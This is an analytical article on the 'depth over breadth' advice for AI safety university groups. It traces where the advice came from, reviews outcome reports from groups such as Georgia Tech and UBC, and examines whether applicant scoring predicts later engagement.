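# Depth over breadth in AI safety university groups

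## The advice and the argument behind it

AI safety university groups are student societies for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, especially catastrophic ones. "Depth over breadth" is the rule of thumb that a group should spend its limited time mainly on its most committed members rather than on raising attendance. The rule comes from student groups in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to help others. Many AI safety groups split off from an EA group on the same campus and kept much of its advice.

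### What the groups do and who supports them

Newcomers usually join through an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course that small cohorts take over several weeks. The student organizers, some of them paid, also run socials, talks, retreats and sometimes research projects. They hold one-to-ones too, which are private conversations, often about a member's career plans. Guiding members' careers is usually a group's main purpose. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), one of the founders wrote that the group aimed to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety, and that nearly all of its more than 15 active members were seriously considering such a career. By late 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups, according to *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collects the views of organizers from 13 of them.

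Organizers use several terms for success. An engaged member takes part regularly and is considering or taking significant action, such as changing careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups, uses a stricter measure, the "highly engaged EA", who has already taken significant action based on careful reasoning and impartial altruism. A placement, which is easier to check, is a member's entry into a paid fellowship or job in AI safety.

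CEA at first supported AI safety groups as a sideline to its work with EA groups. Agustín Covarrubias's *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (December 2023) set out a plan to expand that support within CEA and then move it to an independent organization. This became Kairos, a nonprofit that launched in October 2024 and took over CEA's mentoring program for AI safety organizers. In 2025 Kairos also took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while EA groups stayed with CEA. Its Pathfinder Fellowship offers organizers $500 to start a group, a longer-term budget and regular calls with an experienced mentor. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026). A few people's ideas about how to run a student group can therefore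 reach many groups.

### From a funnel to a slogan

*A model of an EA group*, an undated guide on the website of EA Funds, a grantmaking project that CEA started, already contains the reasoning behind the slogan. Its writer, whose experience was mostly with student groups, pictures a group as a funnel. People enter when they first hear of effective altruism, then gain knowledge and motivation, become deeply engaged, and finally go into high-impact careers. Some leave at every stage, which the writer calls leakage. Nobody wants leakage, but organizers are short of time, and an hour that might persuade one newcomer that EA is reasonable might instead help someone already committed make a detailed career plan. The writer concludes that getting a few people all the way through matters more than moving everyone forward one stage.

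The guide's writer also admits that pushing the people with the highest potential through the funnel "to some extent goes against forming an inclusive and diverse community". The writer calls this a large limitation and leaves it for someone else to deal with. Later versions of the advice tend to drop this admission.

Jessica McCurdy's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (July 2022) is a write-up of the talk that opened CEA's program for new groups, and "Depth over breadth" is among its closing lines. McCurdy argued that someone who dedicates a career to a carefully chosen problem is likely to have orders of magnitude more impact than someone who redirects a few donations. She therefore advised organizers to spend their time roughly in proportion to impact, offering the most interested people many one-to-ones and special sessions, such as one where they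 all apply for career advising. She advised against using attendance as a target because it is so easy to inflate: "just have free snacks and you'll get higher attendance." She also thought organizers should let people go if they stopped coming because they did not accept the core ideas, but should check whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were leaving at a higher rate.

McCurdy still wanted groups to recruit heavily at the start of term, and suggested that this might take more than 90% of an organizer's community-building time for about two weeks. The advice to favor depth over breadth applies after that. She presented the whole list as the team's best guesses, meant more to keep a group from going badly than to make it excellent.

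CEA's program also gave new groups *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) to read, by Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had built up the Stanford EA group. Its list of best practices puts "Advertise aggressively" directly before "Focus on retention and deep engagement over shallow engagement". This advice is mostly compatible with McCurdy's warning against marketing too aggressively. Jeyapragasan wanted everyone who might be interested to hear that the group existed, while McCurdy objected to chasing headcounts and pressing people to stay.

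Sources disagree about which groups need the advice most. McCurdy thought it particularly important for newer groups, since larger ones might have time for broader outreach. The EA Funds guide suggests nearly the opposite, that large groups can reasonably concentrate on people who are already far along and "the converse might be true of groups just starting out". Both views have merit, because a new group has very few hours to spend but also hardly any members to engage in depth. The opening push followed by one-to-ones is a workable compromise, although it doesn't tell a founder what to do if the group has only three lukewarm members by week five.

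By October 2023 the advice was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism's official account of what groups are for. Its *How do EA groups produce impact* (2023) argues that there is a shortage of talented people taking significant action, so groups should work on deeply engaging their most committed members "rather than just shifting some choices of many people".

Sam Robinson, an organizer at the University of St Andrews who had also worked for CEA's groups team, argued for depth in *Things newer (university) group organisers should know about* (January 31, 2024). Robinson wrote that a group of five people who all intend to go into EA careers may have more impact than a group of 100 who attend events but don't intend to take significant action. That is hard to dispute, because the example stipulates that none of the 100 will act. It shows that groups should count committed members, but not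 how to find them. Robinson granted that a larger group has a better chance of finding committed members, but replied that they are still what everyone is after.

Two further examples deal with the use of time:

- In Example A, a group has 20 members. Fifteen enjoy talking about doing good and would like a book club; five want to plan their careers around it. The organizer can run only one program, and Robinson says it should be career planning.
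- In Example B, a two-year-old group has eight reasonably engaged members with two or three hours a week each, and 30 people apply for its introductory fellowship. The group can accept all 30 and have some of the eight lead discussions, or accept fewer and leave the eight free to develop. Robinson would usually accept fewer. The exception is a group whose eight members are about to graduate, which needs successors and may do best to take everyone.

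Example B is the less convincing of the two because the eight would still develop by leading discussions, which Jeyapragasan recommends as a way to learn.

### How AI safety groups took it up

The Harvard and MIT groups reached much the same view after a semester of very large programs. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, from late 2022, describes how they grew in three months from about 15 students reading papers together to two large organizations. Over 230 people applied to their introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, of whom about 60 were still attending at the time of writing. The organizers reported that it worked well to give special attention to participants who were both highly engaged and technically skilled, whom they introduced to professionals in the field. They considered it a mistake to have focused so much on introductory programs, which crowded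 out engineering practice and advanced reading groups. At MIT, the already engaged students had no advanced meetings until late in the term.

The organizers' sincere regret carries some weight because they watched it happen. But they had only one semester to go on, so their regret cannot show that a smaller intake would have done better. They also said they had expanded the fellowship mostly on purpose, because so many good people applied.

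The advice also passed from EA to AI safety groups through written resources. Covarrubias planned a resource center for AI safety organizers, modeled on CEA's center for EA groups. It would combine a guide by Nikola Jurković, a Harvard organizer, with adapted EA material. He expected AI safety groups to need some things of their own, such as technical training and a different way of presenting themselves. CEA hosted the first version of the center, and Kairos runs the current one. The current center's list of career opportunities "kind of works in a funnel", from reading about AI safety through a course and an internship to a full-time job. In 2026, organizers at Georgia Tech restated the advice for AI safety groups.

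The same idea turns up in many places, but these sources are not independent. Robinson worked for McCurdy's team and thanked her for comments. Jeyapragasan, whose Stanford post McCurdy gave to new groups, helped organize the Harvard and MIT retreats. Covarrubias planned CEA's support for AI safety groups and later announced Kairos. Their agreement shows that a well-connected circle of organizers found the advice sensible, but it is weaker evidence than if strangers had reached the same view separately.

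### Three practices under one slogan

An organizer who hears "depth over breadth" might give committed members more time, admit fewer people to courses, or close some events to non-members. People conflate these changes, but each needs its own justification.

Giving committed members more time excludes nobody. The Harvard and MIT organizers did it while running a course for 130 people. This approach is also the only one of the three that McCurdy's post plainly recommends.

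Organizers give two different reasons for admitting only some applicants. Robinson's reason in Example B is to save members' hours. The organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* thought a selective course has better cohorts, provided enough people apply. At a workshop in August 2024, nine of them agreed and two disagreed that a group should be selective about its introductory fellowship, for example by accepting under half of applicants. In discussion, they preferred a threshold of skill or motivation to a fixed acceptance rate. A group with plenty of discussion leaders could reject Robinson's reason and still accept theirs.

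At the same workshop, every organizer who voted backed selective membership, member-only events and the removal of inactive members. They voted on all three as a single claim, so the result doesn't show how much support each had. In practice, groups varied considerably. Some let in everyone who had finished the fellowship and applied, while others judged applications more strictly, and several worried about seeming more exclusive than other clubs on their campus. A closed reading group can keep the discussion at a level that suits people who know the material, which would be a reason to restrict attendance even if organizers had unlimited time.

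### Five premises

Stated as an argument, the case for spending time on the committed few needs five premises:

1. A few members produce most of the value.
2. Organizers' time is scarce.
3. Organizers can tell who those few members will be.
4. Attention changes what those members do.
5. Organizers can give everyone else less at little cost.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that organizers' time is scarce. The Harvard and MIT programs took more than a dozen organizers, each working over ten hours a week, which few groups can match. But scarce time is a reason to do whatever achieves the most per hour, and that could be broad outreach, since emailing a large mailing list takes minutes.

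Much of the case for depth depends on the idea that a few members matter most, which its supporters usually assume. McCurdy gives no figures for "orders of magnitude". Kairos writes that "we assume heavy-tailed returns to talent", meaning that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the results. It therefore typically focuses on those it has identified as most promising, perhaps the top 30% in Pathfinder. The assumption is plausible for research careers, but even if it is true, it helps an organizer only if those few people are recognizable while still students.

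*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that over 90% of one group's organizers and engaged members had come through its fellowship, but that under 20% of fellows become engaged. An organizer who picked favorites in the first week would have to predict which fellows would be in that minority. Organizers can rely less on their own judgment by offering the extra work to everyone and spending time on those who turn up for it.

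Whether attention changes anything depends on what a member would have done without it, or without the group. McCurdy's rule of spending time in proportion to impact ignores this. A brilliant student who is already certain to work on AI safety may have enormous impact and gain almost nothing from ten more hours of conversation, while a hesitant one might gain a lot. The best early evidence that attention matters comes from Jeyapragasan. Stanford first ran its fellowship as one weekly discussion of 15 to 20 people, and only one fellow became more involved. After it switched to groups of two to five fellows per organizer, one to three fellows became highly engaged organizers each quarter. The change is striking, but the whole group was growing fast at the time under an organizer who put in about 40 hours a week, so the smaller groups can't explain all of it.

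The last premise gets the least discussion. Giving casual members less does little harm if they would never have done much anyway. It does more harm if some are late starters or next year's organizers, or if engagement spreads between members, so that a smaller group also produces fewer committed people.

### An invented comparison of hours

A made-up example shows how the premises work together. Suppose an organizer has ten hours and measures success by the expected number of extra people who enter AI safety work. This is the number of people reached times the average rise in each person's chance of entering. Spending the ten hours on one-to-ones with two committed members raises each member's chance by 10 percentage points, which gives 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 expected entrants. Spending them on a talk for 60 people raises each person's chance by 0.2 points, which gives 60 × 0.002 = 0.12, so the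 one-to-ones do better.

If the talk instead raises each listener's chance by 0.4 points, it yields 0.24 and beats the one-to-ones. The two options break even at a third of a point per listener. The result is just as sensitive to the assumptions about the one-to-ones. If the two members had already half made up their minds and the conversations add only 5 points to each member's chance, the one-to-ones yield 0.1 and lose even to the weaker talk. If people who come through one-to-ones go on to do twice as much good as the others, the original 0.2 counts as 0.4, and the talk would have to move each listener by two thirds of a point to match it.

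No organizer could tell these cases apart by watching. To expect one extra entrant, a group would have to hold about eight such talks at 0.2 points per listener, or about four at 0.4 points, and most of the organizers would have graduated by then. The one-to-ones are slow too, at one extra entrant for every fifty hours, but the organizer knows both members by name and can ask them later what made the difference.

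## What groups report about their results

Organizers who publish results usually report how many people applied, how many stayed and how many now work in AI safety. Readers can tell from these counts whether a few members account for most of a group's successes, but it is much harder to tell whether the organizers' attention caused those successes.

### Georgia Tech's outlier year

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had what its organizers call an "outlier year" in 2025-26. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues) reports that more than 15 members entered paid fellowships or full-time roles. Some joined MATS, a competitive program that pairs new researchers with mentors. Others went to METR, which tests what advanced models can do, or into policy work. The organizers advise other groups first to build around exceptional people, and second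 to hold more one-to-one meetings.

The group ran its introductory fellowship twice, with a technical and a policy version each time:

| Intake | Applications | Accepted (approx.) | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, technical | 150 | 58 | 39% |
| Fall, policy | 94 | 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Total | 359 | 169 | 47% |

The acceptance rate rose in spring because far fewer people applied. The organizers say they missed several great applicants in the fall for lack of room. Since "selection is noisy", they recommend running more fellowships whenever there are promising applicants, though they also advise against casting a wide net. Many fellows later dropped out. Technical cohorts ended at about half their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%, so roughly 100 people finished if everyone accepted showed up at the start.

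The group also had between 50 and 100 active members. Fifteen placements would be 9% of the year's accepted fellows, or 15% to 30% of the active members. Either way, a minority produced the results that the group celebrates, as the case for depth predicts. But a count treats every placement equally, so it can't show whether one of the fifteen will matter ten times as much as another. The people placed also may not all have been that year's fellows, and some had certainly been around for longer.

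The retrospective credits three "major success stories" to one-to-ones. Parv had dinner with an organizer, Yixiong, who made him an organizer within about a week. He later did the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Glenn met the two of them to talk about his own research, stayed in touch, and is now continuing at MATS and starting an organization. Andrew joined through a friendship with Yixiong and a one-to-one over pizza. The stories are believable, and Parv's shows how quickly a conversation can lead to responsibility. But *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group's report on 2024-25, already lists Parv and an Andrew among its organizers, so at least the conversation that recruited Parv took place before the outlier year began. Glenn was also already doing research before the organizers gave him any attention.

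The organizers picked three one-to-ones with new people to describe, and it would also help to know how the others went. The group's leaders estimate that they hold about four a week, which would be around 120 over thirty teaching weeks.

Almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety long term, expressed interest in the subject early on. Khire and colleagues offer this as a reason to invest in such people, but it also makes it harder to say what the attention did. The pattern fits equally well whether attention turned early interest into careers or these students were heading for AI safety anyway and gathered in the group. Khire and colleagues don't report how many people showed the same early interest and then drifted away, which an organizer would need to know to use early interest as a guide.

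### The programs that didn't hold people

The best evidence in the Georgia Tech retrospective that participants need attention may be a program that failed. The group ran study cohorts based on ARENA, a curriculum in the engineering skills that alignment research requires, and provided mentoring only when participants asked for it. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the group. The organizers closed the program and concluded that "a demanding curriculum just cannot be hosted in a low contact way".

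A group at the University of British Columbia taught the same curriculum with much more contact. Its facilitator, a doctoral student, met 15 participants in person for four hours a week, with dinner. Lucy and Josh report little dropout in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. The contrast suggests that more contact helped retention, though the facilitator attributed the good attendance mostly to luck and food. The participants got only halfway through the opening chapter in seven weeks. A couple of them expressed interest in AI safety fellowships, but the founders had heard of no acceptances when they wrote.

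The Georgia Tech group had trouble even when its organizers put in time. They suggested research projects, sorted fellowship graduates into teams and acted as mentors themselves, but expect only two of six projects to produce something publishable. They also helped fellows pick possible outside mentors, propose ideas and try short research sprints, but no fellow went on to pursue a project independently. The main complaint on both sides was lack of time. The organizers are unsure whether this is a problem worth solving, since people in the field will eventually have to act on their own initiative. They may be right, but that would mean attention works mainly on people who already have a good deal of initiative, and that the group's successes come more from finding such people than from changing them.

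### A wide entrance

Georgia Tech's group received over 160 applications in 2024-25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 fellows. Fewer than one in five fellows became engaged, so the year produced fewer than about 19 engaged members if there were 96 fellows, or fewer than about 26 if there were 128.

The organizers describe the fellowship as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it admits nearly everyone who will later become engaged, but most of the people it admits will not. A group with such a program can focus on its few committed members only because it first admitted at least five people for each of them. If Georgia Tech had halved its intake without knowing whom to keep, it should have expected to lose about half of its future engaged members.

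In the outlier year, 2025-26, the technical fellowship alone drew 238 applications, up from about 160 the year before. The group also held eight speaker events, with a median attendance of about 45 in spring, and its organizers want marketing to be "everywhere" at the start of the year. They also spent more effort on graduate students and faculty, and sent promising members on trips to Washington and Berkeley. Any of this could have contributed to the placements. Luck could have contributed too, because organizers are more likely to write a retrospective with advice for others after a very good year than after an ordinary one.

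In spring 2022, Georgia Tech's effective altruism group taught an AI safety course to 33 people, about 30 of whom had no earlier involvement with the group. About 15 of the 33 (45%) then planned to work in AI safety. That is more than twice the share of fellows who became engaged members in 2024-25, but the 2022 figure counts plans, which students easily drop.

### Interest without much action

The British Columbia group is a useful comparison with Georgia Tech because its founders, Lucy and Josh, were disappointed. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. In the group's first academic year, more than 50 people took part in its programs, and its social events drew 30 to 50 or more. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, fewer than Josh had expected given so much interest.

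The British Columbia group's seven out of 50 is 14%. Georgia Tech's 15 placements are less than 14% of its accepted fellows but probably more than 14% of its active members, so which group looks better depends on the denominator. The groups also count different outcomes, since Georgia Tech counts paid fellowships and the British Columbia founders count people "actively working" in the field.

The founders also asked participants about their career intentions before and after the technical course, which few groups report doing. At the first and last sessions, participants anonymously rated their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, while the median stayed at 3.5. Josh thinks the course may have had a modest effect and probably didn't have a big one.

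Even the modest effect could be due to people dropping out. The 22 first ratings add up to about 75 and the 16 later ones to about 59, a difference of about 16. If the 16 people at the end were all there at the start, and the six who left had given an average rating of about 2.7, the mean would have risen as much as it did even if nobody changed their mind. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match them up to check.

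Josh started the group partly because he believed students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would sway many of them. The results are evidence against that belief, and so against the hope that breadth alone is enough. They don't show that one-to-ones would have worked better. The group's new organizers plan to hold one-to-ones regularly, along with monthly dinners with local people who work in AI safety, so they may be able to compare results.

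### How quickly it pays off

Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who took part in one of its programs and now work full time at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for what past participants are doing, then staff checked each case by hand and applied what they call a relatively high bar for which organizations to include. Kairos considers the figure conservative. It covers all Kairos programs, including SPAR, a remote program that pairs beginners with research mentors, and the Pathfinder program for organizers, so it isn't a count of what student groups achieved.

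Kairos has also shortened its estimate of how long people take to have an impact. When it started, it expected the most talented people it supported to take one to three years. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising. It attributes the change to urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. But Kairos has existed for only about two years, so it has had more opportunity to observe people who had an impact quickly than those who take longer.

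The revision matters because organizers had been getting different advice. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from 2025, starts from the prospect that AI will soon be able to do nearly all remote work, including safety research. That would limit the time left to train people, which gives groups another reason to choose depth over breadth. The paper advises them to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and to run selective programs and small gatherings. Georgia Tech's organizers reasoned similarly that year. They thought a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only had to refocus their research. The group accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and 53% of master's students in its next technical intake, which fits this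 reasoning.

One reply to the short-timelines advice argued that undergraduates often look more promising than graduate students over two years, because people with little experience have produced some of the best work in AI safety. Kairos's new estimate partly supports this, though it covers a select group that includes people who are not undergraduates. An organizer at the University of Chicago, replying to Georgia Tech's report, guessed that very junior students need three years or more to reach an organization that does good research. Both estimates could be correct, Kairos's for the quickest beginners and the organizer's for typical ones. If so, groups facing a deadline have reason to look for quick learners at every level of study, since a student's degree program is a poor predictor of speed.

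Kairos has concluded that university groups deserve more support. It is setting up a dedicated team for them and wants to start new groups at top universities, let organizers spend time at other groups, and fund regional organizers who each serve several groups. Its staff grew from three in January 2026 to 12, and it aims for 18 by the end of the year. Kairos is therefore concentrating on the most promising individuals while greatly expanding the network of groups that finds them.

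### Asking people who made it

Funders have instead asked people with promising careers what influenced them. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes an invitation-only survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. It covered people doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes work on AI risk. Advisors in each field named people whose careers they expected to be unusually valuable. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and many spent two or three hours on the survey.

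Results varied widely between groups. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, mostly in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave each group points based on how much respondents said it had helped them, and the top ten groups received 63% of the total. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44%. These four were older than many of the others, so they had had more time to influence people.

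Open Philanthropy then weighted each respondent by a guess at the value of that person's career, giving most respondents weights below 100 and a few much larger ones. This raised the top ten groups' share from 63% to 73%. The increase isn't evidence that a few people matter most, because the weights already reflected a belief that some careers are worth far more than others. The unweighted 63% doesn't depend on that belief, but it concerns differences between groups, while an organizer has to choose between members of one group. Rose also reports that the team had thought it plausible that a handful of community-building efforts would turn out over 100 times as influential as the rest, but the actual distribution was substantially flatter.

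In a later survey, from 2023, the same funder asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. University groups came up most often, in 82 answers (25%), according to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do such work, and that people may have had the funder's own grantees in mind when they answered. The influences mostly date from 2020 to 2022.

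Both surveys are strong evidence that university groups have some effect. But they can't separate the effects of deep activities from those of broad ones, since a respondent who names a group might be thinking of a mentor, a reading group or a free book. The testimonials that Bergal collected in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* are more specific. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, gives students in the Harvard group who singled him out much of the credit for changing what he did: "They made sure to bump me to apply to things." Advocates of depth recommend this kind of attention. Wu had also joined a weekly dining-hall discussion of existential risk before Harvard had a formal AI safety group. Bergal says that she cherry-picked the testimonials to some extent.

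Many of the people whom groups helped most were running them. Open Philanthropy notes that a fair number of its respondents had founded or organized the group they credited, and that some said this role was important to how the group influenced them. The short-timelines advice also says that the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been those of the organizers. Giving someone a job to do may therefore be the most effective form of attention, as it seems to have been for Parv. But the students who volunteer to run a group may also be the ones who would have done well without it.

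### What would have happened anyway

None of these reports measures what members would have done otherwise, and people who publish results usually guess. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. The guide calculates that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The same method gives about 20 careers at 2% and about 500 at 50%. For Georgia Tech's 15 placements, it gives one and a half extra people at 10% and seven or eight at 50%.

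Kairos goes further and believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of its 80 cases. It cites surveys from before and after its programs, and the many people who had dealt with no other AI safety program. This is some evidence, but someone who found Kairos first might have found another program a few months later. Interest is also rising without help from organizers. SPAR's applications went from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants cited recent AI news as the trigger.

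Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants, told Bergal that knowing people at Oxford who thought about AI safety had perhaps led her to take it seriously six months sooner, which led to a summer fellowship. Bringing a career forward by half a year does some good, but counting it as a placement would give the group credit for the whole career.

Two programs close to student groups have compared participants with people who didn't take part, and both got less encouraging results than participants' own accounts tend to give. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a residential program for British teenagers in 2023. Three months afterwards, Leaf compared the applicants it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. It found some evidence of positive change, but so little that Leaf's director called the results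 disappointing and stopped prioritizing residential programs. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared people who went to an effective altruism conference in 2023 with people who didn't, and found no significant differences in attitudes or behavior six months later. With about 40 people in each group, the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference as large as the one its data seemed to show. About 200 in each group would have raised that chance to 80%.

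No AI safety group has reported a comparison like these for its one-to-ones. Georgia Tech turned down about 164 applicants in the fall of 2025 and could ask the strongest of them what they are doing now, but that would test the fellowship rather than one-to-ones. To test depth, organizers would have to give extra time to a random selection of promising members and compare them with the rest. One group is too small for this. If each of the 100 or so organizers in Pathfinder picked four promising members and randomly chose two for regular one-to-ones, within a semester there would be about 200 people with one-to-ones and 200 without. Organizers might dislike leaving the choice to chance, although they already have too few hours for everyone who might benefit. Placements are rarer than changes in attitude, so the organizers would need to keep in touch with all 400 people for a few years, including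 those who stopped coming.

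## Choosing whom to invest in, and the charge of elitism

Concentrating on a few members works only if organizers can tell which few to choose. Two EA student groups have checked whether their applicant scores predicted who later got involved, and MATS has run similar checks on applicants to its research fellowship. None of them followed people into their careers, so the results cover only who engages or does well in a program, and those may not be the people who matter most in the end.

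### Scores at Yale and the London School of Economics

Yale's EA group used to advise other groups to run a selective fellowship. Its organizers began to doubt this advice when a couple of people they had barely accepted became extremely engaged. McCurdy and Woodside then compared interview scores with later engagement for four cohorts, from spring 2019 to summer 2020. Interviewers had rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the group had admitted the 15 or so with the highest totals. Afterwards the organizers ranked the fellows in each cohort by how involved they became. Anyone who became the group's president ranked highest, and people who dropped out "never to be seen again" ranked lowest.

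A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations for the four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, none of them significantly different from zero. McCurdy and Woodside tentatively withdrew the advice that groups with room for more fellows should be selective. They planned to accept everyone who completed the application, came to the interview, could commit the time and didn't say anything directly opposed to EA. If more than 30 people qualified, the rest would get a guaranteed place later.

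McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who became involved in the group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. They suspected both that the fellowship makes people engaged and that rejection discourages them. Either way, a group that rejects someone it should have accepted may not get another chance to involve them.

The outcome measure is also flawed, because the top ranks went to people who liked running the group, and someone who left to work on AI safety elsewhere would have ranked low.

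The EA group at the London School of Economics (LSE) did a similar analysis after rejecting about 60% of applicants to its fellowship. The group had scored applicants on a written application and a group interview, in which four to six applicants discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London and debated a moral trade-off. Total scores again didn't predict engagement, because applicants with high interview scores engaged more and those with high written scores engaged less. Within the written part, evidence of altruism and prior knowledge of EA correlated with more engagement, while ratings of open-mindedness and commitment correlated with less.

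It seems unlikely that commitment made students less engaged. The LSE organizer who ran the analysis speculated that committed fellows had spent their time on extra reading, but thought the small sample was the most likely explanation. The small sample is also a reason to doubt the components that seemed to work. Prior knowledge of EA is less useful for selection than it looks, because applicants who had it had probably been coming to events already. Choosing them would improve a group's engagement figures without the fellowship having had much effect.

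### Why scores can look worse than they are

Commenters on the Yale analysis pointed out that it covered only people who had scored well enough to get in. One noted that height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players, but that teams aren't wrong to pick tall players. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. In the paper's simulation, a test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among the 20% who got in.

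The standard correction, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out, estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. In reverse, it shows how much selection should shrink a correlation:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of admitted applicants' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. The formula assumes that the group selected on the score alone and that the score predicts the outcome equally well across its range. If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.5 when a group admits roughly the top quarter. If r is also 0.5, then r′ = 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28, so a respectable predictor would look weak among those admitted.

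Yale was less selective than that. The table shows what each cohort should have produced if the true correlation was 0.5, scores followed a bell curve and the group admitted the top 15 people it interviewed.

| Cohort | Interviewed | u | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
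| Summer 2020 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

Range restriction alone doesn't explain why the scores predicted so poorly, since every observed correlation is well below the expected one. But the cohorts were tiny, so chance could account for much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2020 runs from −0.67 to 0.66. Pooling all four cohorts gives a rough interval of −0.36 to 0.30, and correcting the upper end for range restriction, with u at 0.6, raises it to about 0.46. Yale's scores probably weren't excellent predictors, but they could still have been useful.

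McCurdy and Woodside accepted that their scoring might work after all, but argued that interviews take a lot of time and leave room for bias, so organizers should want some evidence of a benefit before relying on them. This seems right for a group with places to spare. A group with too few places has to choose somehow, and could draw lots among everyone above a basic standard. That would also let it test its scores properly, because low scorers would get in too. The LSE organizers also tracked engagement among rejected applicants, so range restriction is less of a worry there.

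### What a research fellowship found

MATS has many more applicants than a student group and knows more about each of them. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made around 120 offers. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned MATS analysis meant to inform selection for the next cohort, examines how applicants' backgrounds relate to whether any mentor ranked them.

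The number of kinds of AI safety involvement that applicants reported barely predicted whether they were ranked. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher count about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Years of involvement predicted ranking somewhat better, at about 60%. MATS suggests that a simple count can't distinguish one serious program from several superficial ones. An organizer who counts the events a member has attended has the same problem.

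The best of these predictors, at about 65%, was a question scored by how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. Mentors ranked 15% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question and 4% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. The question may work partly because it rewards people who already see the field as insiders do. It's questionable to reward this in newcomers, who join an introductory course to learn about the field.

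Mentors' rankings are only predictions. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* instead uses mentors' ratings of how fellows performed in three earlier cohorts. Features such as education, coding test results and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS writes that the share was below 25% in every cohort, but two of these figures are higher. Fitting several features to fewer than 70 fellows per cohort probably makes the figures too high. But they cover only people who got into a very competitive program, so the same features might predict more among all applicants. MATS concludes that selecting from applications is "fundamentally hard", but data on successful applicants alone can't support so broad a claim. Its view that fine distinctions among the top fifth are largely guesswork is more plausible.

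Applicants to MATS are also very different from first-year students. They have decided they want to do research, and many have a record that reviewers can assess, while first-year students have very little. Newcomers probably vary more in how interested they are, though, which could make the least interested easier to spot.

Organizers who favor depth can choose people during the fellowship instead of from an application form. Khire and colleagues advise groups to "deliberately identify potential talent in the fellowship", when organizers have had a chance to get to know people. An organizer should learn more from several weeks of discussion than from an interview, though neither the Yale nor the LSE analysis tested this. A group could easily test it by having discussion leaders write down in week three which fellows they expect to be engaged a year later. The leaders would have to keep the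 list from whoever arranges one-to-ones, since that person might favor the listed fellows and so help make the predictions come true.

The evidence so far therefore counts more against selective admission than against extra attention. Mistakes about attention are also easier to fix. An organizer who has spent time on the wrong person can start meeting someone else next month, but a rejected applicant will probably never come back.

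### What organizers believe

Organizers of AI safety groups favor selection more than these results would suggest. The 2024 exercise that gathered views from 13 groups began in June with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers. The people running it then asked 11 groups to write retrospectives separately, so that they wouldn't simply adopt one another's opinions, and received seven. In August, about 15 organizers met at a workshop, voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them.

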